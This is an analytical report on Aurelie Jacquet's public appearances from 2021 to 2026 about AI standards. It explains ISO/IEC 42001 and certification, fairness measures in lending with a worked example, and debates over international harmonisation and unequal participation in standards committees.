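# Aurelie Jacquet's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI standards, 2021 to 2026

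## Who Aurelie Jacquet is and what AI standards do

Aurelie Jacquet is a lawyer and consultant who has chaired Australia's national committee on artificial intelligence standards since December 2018. The committee, IT-043, is part of Standards Australia, the national standards body. It forms Australia's position in SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), the joint committee in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards. An AI standard is a voluntary document in which experts, working through a recognised standards body, set out terms, processes or requirements for AI. Since at least 2021, Jacquet has argued in podcasts, interviews, panels and talks that standards are a practical route to responsible AI, which means identifying and managing the legal, social and safety risks of AI when building and using it.

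### Career and interests

Jacquet holds law degrees from France and Australia and practised for more than 18 years in financial services, according to Standards Australia's undated profile, *Aurelie Jacquet*. She started as a litigator. In 2026 she told Miah Hammond-Errey, host of the Australian podcast Technology and Security, that litigators have to become experts in any subject very quickly, and that one of her cases had depended on how to construct a tower.

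She moved from the courts to capital markets, where she ran compliance for algorithmic traders, whose software buys and sells without a person approving each order. She was in finance when the 2008 crisis hit and regulators turned against algorithmic trading. According to Standards Australia, she concluded that an industry should agree on good practice early and across borders. Doing so separates careful firms from careless ones and may spare all of them a harsh response from regulators. Many of her later arguments draw on those years, and avoiding strict regulation was part of the lesson from the beginning.

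She also worked in the privacy function of a large organisation. Her interest in AI ethics dates to 2016, according to Flores (2021) in *#138 Standardisation and Governance of AI with Aurelie Jacquet*, the notes to an episode of the podcast Data Futurology.

Her government and international roles are mostly advisory. *Think Tank to help Australian business scale AI* (Trend, 2022) lists her as an expert in a working group on AI classification and risk at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD (2024) later thanked her, among others associated with its expert group on AI incidents, for contributing to a paper. She was also one of the first members of the New South Wales government's AI advisory committee (iTnews, *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*). By 2026 she said she sat on the state's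 "AI Assessment Committee", apparently the body described in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. State agencies must refer an AI system to that body when the state's assessment framework rates it a high or critical risk, but the agencies make the final decision. FST, a trade publication, also lists her as a member of a temporary expert group that advised the federal government on AI from February to June 2024.

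Jacquet also advises companies on the practices she recommends in public. She is chief executive of Ethical AI Consulting, and her clients include companies in the ASX 20, the twenty largest on the Australian stock exchange, and in the American Fortune 500. In the 2026 podcast she cited the Responsible AI Lens from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and a report by the Commonwealth Bank on its use of AI as examples of good practice, and told listeners she had worked on both. She has also co-chaired a programme to certify AI used in lending. This work has taught her what companies find workable, but it also gives her a commercial interest in more companies adopting standards. Her claims about the business benefits of adoption therefore need independent evidence.

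### How experts make a standard

Votes in SC 42 belong to countries, not to companies or individual experts. *Technical Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching module from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), explains that participants act under mandates from their national standards bodies. Australian experts therefore meet in IT-043 to read and debate the drafts and settle the country's position. Jacquet chairs those discussions and leads the Australian delegation.

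Smaller working groups do the drafting. Each has a convenor who runs the meetings, and each document has an editor who looks after its text. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), the convenors and editors, along with the committee's chair and manager, form the leadership that carries out the agreed programme. Editors often come from industry. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists Marta Janczarski of Microsoft Ireland as project editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Jacquet recommends most.

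A draft passes through several rounds of comment, from approved work item to committee draft, draft international standard and final draft. Members try to reach consensus, which means working through serious objections but does not require everyone to agree. Each country then casts one vote. The final ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for AI applications* (2023) ran for eight weeks, from 10 October to 5 December 2023, according to the document's cover. Jacquet gives the one-country-one-vote rule as a main reason for preferring ISO to other forums, although equal votes do not give a small delegation the staff or industrial weight of the United States or China.

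Standards take time to develop. In June 2023 Jacquet presented the status of each SC 42 project in Ethical AI Consulting's *Responsible AI-enabled Financial Services* (2023). ISO/IEC 42001 was then a final draft and came out that December. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, was an approved work item with no committee draft yet, and came out in 2025. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business body that favours standards, concedes in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that the process is often slow compared with the technology. Output has still grown, from 17 published standards and 30 in development in Jacquet's slides to 39 published and 45 in development by October 2025, according to Standards Australia (2025).

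APEC (2024), the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, sorts AI standards into governance, management system and technical standards. ISO/IEC 38507, for example, covers how using AI affects the way an organisation's leaders govern it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard and covers an organisation's policies, processes and controls (concrete measures, such as tests or reviews, that keep risks within bounds). ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, and the 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks.

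### Standards, laws and company policies

Unlike a law, an ISO standard is voluntary until a regulator cites it in a rule or a customer writes it into a contract. Both happen often, as ASPI points out, so a supplier may have little choice if its largest customer insists on a standard. The legal effect also varies from place to place. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that officially aligns with the EU's AI Act, is presumed to comply with the law. ISO's own standards remain voluntary there unless the European standards bodies adopt them. ICC adds that, in any jurisdiction, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the law.

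A company's internal policy is a third kind of document, even when the company calls it a standard. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) summarises a panel on which a Microsoft speaker described the company's "Responsible AI Standard" as a way to align its product, engineering and sales teams. Microsoft can rewrite that document whenever it likes, without a vote by national committees.

The word "standards" has recently become more confusing in Australia because the federal government plans a set of binding rules called "Australian Standards for AI", while Jacquet's committee works on voluntary standards. Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reports that the rules would include requirements on where developers put large data centres and how those centres use electricity and water. The government opened consultation with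 PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, among the subjects.

### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it. Its structure matches that of older ISO standards for quality and information security, so a company can use them together. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen personal loan applications. The model approves applicants with high scores, refuses those with low scores and passes the rest to staff.

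The bank first decides the scope of its management system, meaning which parts of the business and which AI systems it will cover. It might include the loan model and leave out a chatbot that answers staff questions. Any later certificate applies only to what is in scope, so an outsider should check the scope first.

The bank then assesses the risks by working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would matter. For instance, a model trained on data from years of low interest rates may make inaccurate predictions about borrowers once rates rise. The bank must also assess the model's impact on people outside the bank. It might refuse loans to recent migrants with short credit histories, although most of them would repay. An assessment of only the bank's own risks might miss this error because it could cost the bank very little.

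The bank then chooses controls for the risks it has found. It has to compare them with the reference controls in the standard's annex and justify any it leaves out. For the loan model, it might check refusal rates across groups of applicants before release, have staff review borderline refusals and keep the old scoring method as a fallback.

Once the model is running, the bank monitors it. In her 2023 slides, Jacquet divided this into identifying an acceptable range of performance, watching for departures from it and adapting the controls. For example, if the bank expects 2 to 3 per cent of approved borrowers to default within a year and the figure reaches 3.5 per cent, the credit team investigates and may suspend the model. The bank chooses these numbers itself. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum default rate or maximum gap between groups of applicants.

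The bank's own auditors then check whether staff do what the procedures require. If the bank wants a certificate, an independent body checks this too. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies. If an auditor finds that the 3.5 per cent alert went unread for six weeks, the bank has to deal with the missed alert, find out why nobody read it and change the procedure. The standard's term for this is continual improvement, and the bank then returns to its risk assessment with better information.

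### What a certificate covers

When an organisation is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an independent body states that its management system meets the standard's requirements. Certification does not show that a given model is safe or accurate. The auditor of the imaginary bank reads records, interviews staff and follows some cases through the system, but does not rescore the loan applications or measure how often the model is wrong. The bank could hold a valid certificate even if its model refused one creditworthy applicant in ten, provided the bank had assessed that problem, decided on a response and kept to it.

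The audit covers individual systems to some extent. ICC notes that organisations with high-risk AI must have system-level controls, including impact assessments, and a bank that had never tested its loan model would struggle to satisfy an auditor. But the auditor checks whether suitable controls exist and operate. Other standards, the ISO/IEC 42119 series, cover how to test an AI system. MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, has contributed to that series.

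Promotional language tends to blur this point. In its summary of ISO/IEC 42001, ISO says organisations can use the standard to govern AI confidently, "ensuring ethical deployment", which is more than a management system can ensure. Jacquet was also imprecise in the 2026 podcast, where she described certification as showing that an AI system has the right controls in place. That description fits schemes that examine individual systems better than it fits ISO/IEC 42001.

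### The appearances

There are usable records of eleven appearances by Jacquet between 2021 and 2026. Two of the dates need explaining. The programme for her SC 42 talk on finance gives 14 June without a year, but the slides of Northey (2023), who spoke in the same session, are dated 14 June 2023. Jacquet's own slides are consistent with that year, since they cite a 2023 report and list ISO/IEC 42001, which was published that December, as a final draft. CastFox's *Technology and Security* gives a release date of 24 March 2026 for the podcast with Hammond-Errey.

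Standards Australia's *Unlocking the potential of AI* summarises a May 2023 workshop, the first in a series for businesses. *Workshop recordings*, a page from CSIRO, the national science agency, lists two later sessions with Jacquet without dates. One was probably the workshop that NATA's *Accreditation Matters Platinum Sponsor* announced for 29 February 2024. Digital Watch's report of the Internet Governance Forum session, *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), was written by software, and the publisher does not guarantee its accuracy. The only source for the Delhi summit is a news item, Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence in the APEC Region* (2023). Jacquet seems to have given the talk *Implementing GenAI responsibly* (2024) to an insurance audience, but the event is unidentified.

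| Date | Event | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2021 | Data Futurology, episode 138 | Podcast interview, one hour | Audio; show notes by Flores |
| 16 November 2022 | CSIRO series on AI leaders | Written interview | Full text by Trend |
| 23 May 2023 | Introduction to Standards for AI, Standards Australia and National AI Centre | Online panel | Recording; summary by Standards Australia |
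| 14 June 2023 | SC 42 workshop, session on finance | Talk | Slides; session video |
| 2023, month unknown | Standards for Responsible and Inclusive AI | Webinar, Jacquet as host | Recording listed by CSIRO |
| October 2023 | Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto, session 465 | Panel | Transcript and machine-made report from Digital Watch |
| December 2023 | Global Partnership on AI summit, Delhi | Presentation | News summary by Standards Australia |
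| Probably 29 February 2024 | What is the AI Management System Standard? | Webinar panel | Recording listed by CSIRO |
| 2024, event unknown | Implementing GenAI responsibly | Talk | Slides |
| 17 October 2025 | SC 42 plenary, Sydney (20–24 October) | Written statement | Quotation in a release by Standards Australia |
| 24 March 2026 | Technology and Security | Podcast interview | Audio; full rough transcript |

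## Interviews and talks before ChatGPT: why Australia should help write AI standards

According to O'Brien in *Debunking AI Myths with AI Visionary Aurélie Jacquet*, Jacquet wrote the 2018 proposal for Australia to develop AI standards, which led to her chairing IT-043. Her reasons appear in a podcast from January 2021, a Standards Australia profile, a CSIRO interview from November 2022 and the slides of a talk on finance. She gave the talk in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, but the slides do not mention generative AI and mostly restate her earlier case.

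### The Data Futurology podcast, January 2021

Felipe Flores interviewed Jacquet for an hour. The written record is his show notes, which consist of a paragraph on her career and three short quotations without context. The notes wrongly call her the chair of Standards Australia, when she chairs its AI committee. According to Flores, she found that all the legal initiatives on AI were overseas and turned to standards so that Australia could take part in the international work.

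The notes leave out a step in this reasoning. Presumably she thought that a country without AI laws could still influence documents that foreign regulators and customers would rely on. Standards Australia (2020) listed the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany among the countries that had made AI standards a national priority. Their involvement was a reason for Australia to join, though it also meant that Australia would be competing with much larger delegations.

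In the first quotation, Jacquet said the question of how to manage privacy, bias and accountability kept coming back. These concerns can conflict. For example, a lender that wants to know whether its model treats recent migrants worse has to record which applicants are migrants, but a privacy officer may not want it to hold that information. It is unclear from the quotation whether she discussed such conflicts. In another quotation, she warned that a system's output can be problematic without the right controls or filters. This was an early and very general version of a point she later developed.

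### Legal and statistical fairness

Jacquet also said that a company's solution for bias should "strongly align with the legal principles of fairness and bias". This matters because engineers can choose from many numerical measures of fairness, and a model can pass one while failing another.

Two common measures of fairness are statistical parity and equalised odds. A lending model meets statistical parity if it approves the same share of applicants in every group. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that equalised odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. For loans, this means the approval rate for creditworthy applicants is the same in every group, and so is the approval rate for applicants who would default.

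The numbers below are the writer's illustration, not Jacquet's. In both groups, the model approves 90 per cent of people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 100 |
| Total approved | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |
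| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The model meets equalised odds exactly and misses statistical parity by 21 percentage points. Let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *f* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then *tr* + *f*(1 − *r*). Equalised odds means that *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, so the difference between their approval rates is (*t* − *f*)(*r*A − *r*B), which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model approves would-be defaulters as often as people who would repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also finds that a classifier can satisfy both measures only when the base rates match or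 the classifier is random.

Suppose the bank insists on equal approval rates and keeps its total at 1,310 loans, so each group gets 655. Even with perfect foresight, it would have to refuse at least 145 people in group A who would repay and lend to at least 155 people in group B who would default.

The last row of the table is a third possible measure, which the model also fails. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a related conflict. When base rates differ, a risk score generally cannot both indicate the same level of risk in every group and keep its errors balanced between groups.

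Statistics cannot determine which measure the bank should use, but the law may rule some options out. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, sets out the American rules. Lenders may not intentionally base decisions on race or gender. They also may not use neutral-looking practices that produce disparities between such groups, unless differences in creditworthiness justify the disparities. Courts have accepted no other business objective as a justification. An American bank might therefore be able to defend the 21-point gap if its model tracks credit risk accurately. If A and B were racial groups, however, closing the gap by giving group B a lower pass mark would be much harder to defend. An engineer who aimed only for statistical parity could make a defensible model unlawful, which is a good reason to take Jacquet's advice.

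Legal alignment also has drawbacks. The same audit describes risk predictions that a lender could make more accurate by including race and gender in the model, but that would violate fair lending law, so a company that follows the law may have to leave a known error in place. The law also differs between countries, and the quotation does not specify which country's principles Jacquet meant. In Australia, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (2020) had warned only weeks earlier that biased systems could make unfair and potentially unlawful decisions. According to CSIRO's *New tools for Fairer AI* (2020), that paper gave companies practical guidance on making decisions that are fair, accurate and consistent with human rights. An international standard can require a bank in any country to test for bias and record its choice of measure, but it can hardly make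 that choice for every bank, so the bank still needs legal advice in each market.

### The Standards Australia profile

The profile evidently dates from 2022, since it places Jacquet's 2021 awards in the previous year. She argued in it that data and AI "know no boundaries", so standards offer an international, interoperable approach that lets different countries' rules work together. She valued ISO's record of reaching consensus on difficult subjects, as well as its one-country-one-vote rule. Her committee allowed her to work with about 200 experts worldwide and hear the views of the 29 countries then participating in SC 42. She said she could not find such a resource anywhere else.

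This is a good argument for having international standards, but a weaker one for Australia helping to write them. An Australian company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 whoever drafted it. The effort is justified if Australian experts change drafts in ways that suit Australian companies or the public, or learn things in the meetings that they couldn't learn from the published text. Jacquet offers her own experience as evidence that they learn from taking part. Standards Australia gave her an award for shaping international standards to the country's benefit, but its profile does not name a provision that she or her committee changed.

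The profile also repeats her lesson from algorithmic trading, that early agreement on good practice can distinguish careful firms and may prevent a backlash. The first claim is plausible because customers and regulators cannot easily see how a company runs its algorithms, and a shared standard gives them something to check. This works best if careless companies find the standard hard to meet. If every company can get the certificate, customers and regulators learn very little from it. A small, careful company may also go without one because it cannot afford the audit.

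I would put less weight on the second half.

Regulators tend to react to the worst conduct in an industry, and the companies responsible for that conduct do not have to follow a voluntary standard. The history of algorithmic trading also cannot show what regulators would have done if traders had agreed on good practice before 2008.

### Certifying one lending system

Jacquet had also worked on a practical way to tell careful lenders from careless ones. With Suraj Madnani of American Express, she co-chaired the lending and collections working group of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that relies on its corporate members' support. The institute's *Announcing the 2021 RAII Leadership Award Winners* names both for this work.

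Standards Australia's profile was premature in calling the result the world's first independent, accredited certification programme of its kind. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program* (2022), the Standards Council of Canada was still reviewing the lending scheme in June 2022, and a joint review with American and British bodies was due to follow.

The scheme assesses a single AI system, including its data, its model and the setting where a company uses it. The institute first maps possible harms. For lending, it found that an opaque system could make it harder for customers to spot errors in their eligibility, loan amount or price. Assessors then work through 89 questions in six areas: system operations, explainability, accountability, consumer protection, bias and fairness, and robustness. They generally score each answer 0 (needs improvement),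 1 (satisfactory), 3 (good) or 5 (excellent).

A system needs at least half the available points in every area. Its total then determines its level, from "certified" at 50 per cent to platinum at 80 per cent. The scale is stricter than its labels suggest, because a system with "satisfactory" answers throughout would earn only 20 per cent and fail. The minimum for each area stops a lender from making up for a failure on bias with good scores elsewhere. But if the six areas carried equal weight, a system with 50 per cent on bias and 90 per cent on everything else would average 83 per cent and reach platinum, and a customer who saw only the platinum mark would not know that bias was the weak point.

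In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *First Independent Certification of Responsible AI Launches* (2023), Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the institute compared the scheme to rating individual buildings instead of the real estate company that owns them. She explained that each use of AI has its own risks and needs its own controls. In American lending, for instance, an assessor has to consider the history of racial discrimination.

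A lender with ten AI systems could bring all of them under one ISO/IEC 42001 management system, whereas the institute's approach would require ten assessments. Outsiders would learn more about each system from those assessments, but they would still depend on the assessor's judgement about fairness. The institute calls for bias tests with "appropriate" definitions of fairness, so the assessor would have to choose between measures, a choice Jacquet wanted the law to guide.

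The scheme's first trial produced less than its promoters had expected. The Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot* described an audit by an accredited outside auditor. In spring 2023, Cybersecurity Law Report wrote that the accounting firm EY was assessing automated lending at ATB Financial, a Canadian bank, and that Canadian approval looked likely by summer.

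The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes a different test. The system suggested topics for bank staff to raise with customers and did not decide on loans. The institute's own team scored the evidence, and ATB was a member of the institute. The system received a provisional certification. The pilot showed that assessors could apply the method to a real system, but it did not test whether certified lending models treat borrowers better.

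### The CSIRO interview, November 2022

Trend published the interview on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jacquet was by then leading the AI at Scale Think Tank, a group of advisers at CSIRO's National AI Centre. She defined AI at scale as AI that organisations use in their daily business to deliver good, fit-for-purpose products that people across the community adopt.

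She divided the obstacles into technical and organisational ones. Companies needed data, computing power, networks, hardware and tools, as well as an AI strategy and processes for overseeing their models. She said every organisation experimenting with AI had part of the answer, and the think tank would help them share what they had learned. Her technical list best fits a company that builds or trains its own systems. ChatGPT soon let employees use AI through a web browser, which removed much of the technical barrier for simple uses but did not solve the problem of oversight.

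Jacquet also wanted a common vocabulary. She said people in business, law, data science, design, risk management and ethics would disagree widely about what AI is, whether data can be biased and what counts as fair. In the loan example above, a data scientist could call the model fair because its error rates match, a customer advocate could object to approval rates of 76 and 55 per cent, and a lawyer might ask whether creditworthiness explains the difference. Shared definitions would help them see what they disagree about, although they would still have to decide what the bank should do.

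Her case for an international outlook was partly commercial. An AI system can sit anywhere in a supply chain, and its training data can come from anywhere, so Australian organisations need to follow foreign technology and regulation. She argued that internationally recognised standards could make development easier and help Australian products enter foreign markets. This makes sense where a foreign buyer already asks for the standard. She based the claim on her work with international organisations and gave no figures or examples of companies that had won sales this way.

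She was optimistic about AI itself, which she thought could reveal blind spots and help people rethink how they work, as well as cut costs. She repeated the common comparison of AI to "the new electricity" and said that it could empower people if they had broad access to it and used it appropriately. The comparison suits a general-purpose tool, but it makes standardisation sound easier than it is. Engineers can specify the voltage at a socket whatever the customer plugs in, whereas the risks of an AI model depend heavily on its use, which is why the lending scheme assessed one use at a time.

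### The finance talk, June 2023

Jacquet spoke at an SC 42 workshop in a session with speakers from Singapore's financial regulator and the Commonwealth Bank, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Her slides open with the obstacles to adopting AI. In a later slide on the difficulty of moving from a trial to a working product, she cites a 2019 estimate that a company might build a simple AI tool or proof of concept in two months but need another 6 to 18 months to prepare its processes and data for the next stage.

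She then matched questions that a financial company might have with SC 42 documents. A bank can use the ISO/IEC 5259 series to judge whether its data is good enough, ISO/IEC 23894 to identify the risks it should consider, and ISO/IEC TR 24027 to understand bias. In June 2023, eleven of the twenty standards and series on the Ethical AI Consulting slides were still drafts or newly approved projects. ISO/IEC TR 24027 was already available, but SC 42 had not finished its guidance on how to treat unwanted bias.

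On risk, she described continuous monitoring as keeping AI systems "on a tight leash". On ethics, she wanted companies to move from asking "Can we do it?" to "Should we do it?" The second question goes further than her 2021 remark about legal fairness, since a bank may decide against a lawful product. The documents she listed on ethical concerns and impact assessment can help a bank work out who might be harmed and how badly, but its managers still have to decide whether the benefits justify the harm.

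She summed up the case for standards as the "3Rs", saying that a robust, repeatable and internationally recognised process allows companies to scale AI responsibly. She had used almost the same words in the CSIRO interview seven months earlier. Repeatability helps an auditor check that staff treat similar cases alike, and international recognition can save a company from explaining its methods again in each country. But neither makes the method correct, because if a bank picks a measure of fairness that conflicts with the law, a repeatable process will apply that measure to every applicant.

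## Panels and statements from 2023 to 2025: standards as common ground between countries

Jacquet's earlier interviews mostly explained why a company, or Australia, should take an interest in standards. In late 2023 she spoke at international meetings in Kyoto and Delhi, where she also explained how standards could help governments with different laws. Her fullest account was on a panel on 12 October 2023 at the Kyoto meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum on internet policy. Digital Watch published the transcript.

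In May she had joined a panel at Standards Australia's first AI workshop for businesses, alongside Kobi Leins, an expert on her committee, and Louise McGrath of the Australian Industry Group. According to Standards Australia, the panellists rejected the idea that international standards stifle innovation and said standards reduce barriers to trade. The written summary does not attribute remarks to individual panellists, so it shows only that Jacquet took part.

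### Standards as an "agile tool"

The AI Standards Hub, a British project that helps people use and contribute to AI standards, organised the Kyoto session. The other panellists were Nikita Bhangu of the British government, Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Ashley Casovan, who spoke about Canada. Casovan was executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, where Jacquet had worked on the lending certificate.

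Jacquet began by saying that papers from 2017 had described standards as an agile tool for international governance. She did not name the papers or define "agile". Presumably she meant that experts can write a standard without a treaty, and that any government can then use it without waiting for others. Her examples fit that reading. New South Wales had drawn on standards for its AI assurance framework, which she said was mandatory for public services using AI. The federal government had cited standards on bias in its guidance on ChatGPT and other generative AI.

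A government can evidently adopt a finished standard quickly, but it may wait years for one. ISO/IEC 42001 was a focus of Australia's 2020 roadmap but was still a final draft when Jacquet spoke. Europe has since had a worse delay, which affects the law too because the EU's AI Act depends on standards. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the bodies writing those standards missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028.

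Jacquet also drew again on her years in finance, saying that best practices would help keep new regulation "industry informed". This makes sense because officials who do not know how a trading algorithm works are likely to write poor rules for it. But companies that inform the rules can also steer them, so her argument should include a safeguard against that.

### Small delegations and volunteer experts

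Jacquet told the panel that Australia had a "small yet powerful delegation". Most of its experts were new to standards in 2018 and could not attend every meeting, so they worked with other small countries to make SC 42's procedures manageable for delegations of their size. The experts are volunteers, and the government helped those from non-profits and smaller businesses to travel, including to the committee's plenary in Vienna the following week. Jacquet again named no text that the delegation had changed.

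Jacquet added that people who had not helped to write a standard often struggled to understand the finished document. Australian experts had therefore started writing white papers on the background to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the work on bias and sustainability. These papers may help a company apply a standard, but they come too late for anyone who wanted to change it. Jacquet conceded that mostly larger organisations take up standards. She said discussions on making them easier for smaller firms to use were continuing, but did not offer a solution.

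The other panellists also worried about resources. Bhangu said that most British technology companies are small or medium-sized and often have no standards expert, while large companies tend to represent the industry. Her own department had a very small technical team. Casovan said that Canadian officials were struggling to process all the input from an open consultation.

They differed more on what to do about it. Casovan wanted to begin with particular uses of AI and the harms they cause, because discussing all AI in all settings makes it hard to involve the right people. She gave Canada's Indigenous groups as an example of people missing from the conversation. Jacquet mostly emphasised ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to any organisation and any use of AI. She said it would allow AI systems to be certified, whereas Casovan distinguished more carefully between standards for an organisation's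 management system, standards for a product and certification of individuals.

Lee said Singapore adopts much of what others have done and spends its limited resources on gaps, especially testing. It had built AI Verify, a set of process checks and software tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and had released it as open source so that anyone could contribute. This may be a better use of a small staff than sending experts to many committees, since a testing tool is useful even if no other country votes for it. Australia's approach has the advantage of giving it a say in documents that foreign regulators may later cite.

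### Harmonisation without unification

In the closing round, Lee said it was important to avoid fragmented standards and regulations. Jacquet, who spoke next, put more value on letting countries differ. She thought it was good to see different practices and regulatory initiatives, and said of standards: "It's not about unification, it's about harmonization." The two positions are compatible, because Lee also said that "interoperable" standards would do.

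She made a similar case in Delhi that December, at a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. According to Standards Australia's summary, which does not quote her, she described SC 42's main standards and discussed how adopting them could support harmonised approaches to regulation. She and Standards Australia also previewed a joint paper on using standards to scale AI in the Asia-Pacific.

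Lee described Singapore's work with the United States, which illustrates how interoperability could save effort. Singapore had compared its AI guidelines with the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and recorded where the two matched and differed. A company that already follows one framework can use such a comparison, known as a crosswalk, to see what the other adds.

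The number of crosswalks grows quickly with the number of countries. If *n* countries each compare their framework with every other country's, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks. If each compares its framework with one international standard, they need only *n*. The difference is small for the four countries on the panel (six crosswalks or four) but large for 50 countries (1,225 or 50).

The shortcut loses some detail. One country might require companies to publish an impact assessment, while another requires them only to keep it on file. Both rules could match the same clause of an international standard, but a company that only kept its assessment on file would break the first country's rule. A common standard can show a company where to look for differences, but someone still has to read both laws.

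### A company selling in Australia and Singapore

In the 2026 podcast, Jacquet used Singapore's local adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which she dated to February 2025, as an example of interoperability. When a country adopts an international standard, its national standards body issues the text as a national standard. Australia has its own version, AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. In April 2025 Standards Australia (2025) announced training on the standard in eight Southeast Asian countries besides Singapore, including the Philippines and Thailand. The standard remains voluntary after adoption, and regulators do not have to accept a certificate as proof of compliance with the law.

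An imaginary Melbourne company that sells credit-scoring software to lenders in Australia and Singapore could run one management system for both, with the same staff responsible for risk, the same method of assessing impacts and the same procedure for when the model's performance drops. A lender in Singapore would recognise the controls because Singapore's national standard describes them. The company would still have to do a lot of other work separately for each country.

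| Task | Work the company can share | Work it must do for each country |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Roles, procedures, records and internal audits | Checking those procedures against local law |
| Bias testing | Software and test methods | Tests on local borrowers; legal advice on which groups and fairness measures matter |
| Personal data | A register of what data it holds and where it came from | Compliance with Australia's Privacy Act and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act |
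| Proof for customers | One ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if buyers trust the body that issued it | Requirements of each lender and its financial regulator |
| Other schemes | Test results and documents it can reuse | AI Verify, if a Singapore buyer asks for it; the state framework, if a New South Wales agency buys the software |

The second row would probably cost the most. A model trained on Australian borrowers may rank people in Singapore inaccurately even if the company's procedures are good, and a certificate would not reveal this. The savings, mainly from procedures and paperwork, could matter a good deal to a small exporter that can afford the audit, but Jacquet gave no estimate of them in Kyoto.

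### Equal votes and unequal resources

The equal vote that Jacquet values comes after working groups have spent years on the text. SC 42 had 45 standards in development in October 2025. If a volunteer with a full-time job can follow three drafts closely, a country needs 15 volunteers to cover them all. A country with seven volunteers has an equal vote on all 45 but can follow only 21 closely enough to form its own view.

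Research on European standards bodies points to the same problem among individual experts. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed members of the committee writing standards for the AI Act. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. Gornet also found that large multinationals were over-represented in the European bodies and had considerable influence.

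Gornet did not study SC 42. National votes there may limit what any one company can do, although a multinational can have employees on several national committees. But taking part requires similar resources, and all four Kyoto panellists described shortages of staff, time or money.

Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, which represents about 200 consumer groups in around 100 countries, put the complaint more sharply from the audience in Kyoto. She said that industry and technical experts dominate standards work and that consumers' interests are often considered at the end. She argued that consumer groups could contribute evidence, because many of them test products and handle complaints. Borrowers' complaints could indeed reveal a problem that a lender's engineers had not thought to test for.

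Jacquet did not answer Hamblett directly because the session was nearly over and she used her last turn to discuss interoperability. Her earlier remarks partly answer the point. Travel funding lets some volunteers attend, and small delegations can split up meetings or push together for a workable schedule. These measures mostly help people already on a national committee. A consumer group with two employees would also need funding for the months of reading between meetings.

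Australia hosted the SC 42 plenary in Sydney from 20 to 24 October 2025, which presumably made attendance cheaper for Australians. Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts. In a statement for the event, Jacquet called the choice of Australia as host a testament to her committee's leadership. She also said that Australian experts had worked with 49 other countries since 2017 on "internationally recognised best practices", covering data quality, bias, risk management, testing and certification. In Kyoto, she had said that Australia joined in 2018 and had spoken of more than 60 countries.

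The sponsors included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and a university institute. Sponsors do not get votes, and meetings need funding, but companies that sell AI helped to fund a meeting on standards that their customers may one day require. A consumer group would be unlikely to do the same.

### Value choices in technical documents

A more even mix of experts would still leave open who should make the value choices in a standard. Gornet argues that standards contain such choices even when they define apparently technical terms. One example is the choice between measures of fairness. A parliament could debate which one lenders should use, but if a committee decides, few voters will know that it had a choice.

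According to Gornet, however, standards bodies often avoid hard choices and keep their documents general. The standards then repeat the ethical principles they were supposed to make precise, leaving someone else to decide what those principles require. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, which Just Security published in June 2026, argues that the company providing the AI usually makes that decision. If there is no published limit on errors, the provider writes down what it considers acceptable, and a court may later treat that document as the best available guide to what the law requires.

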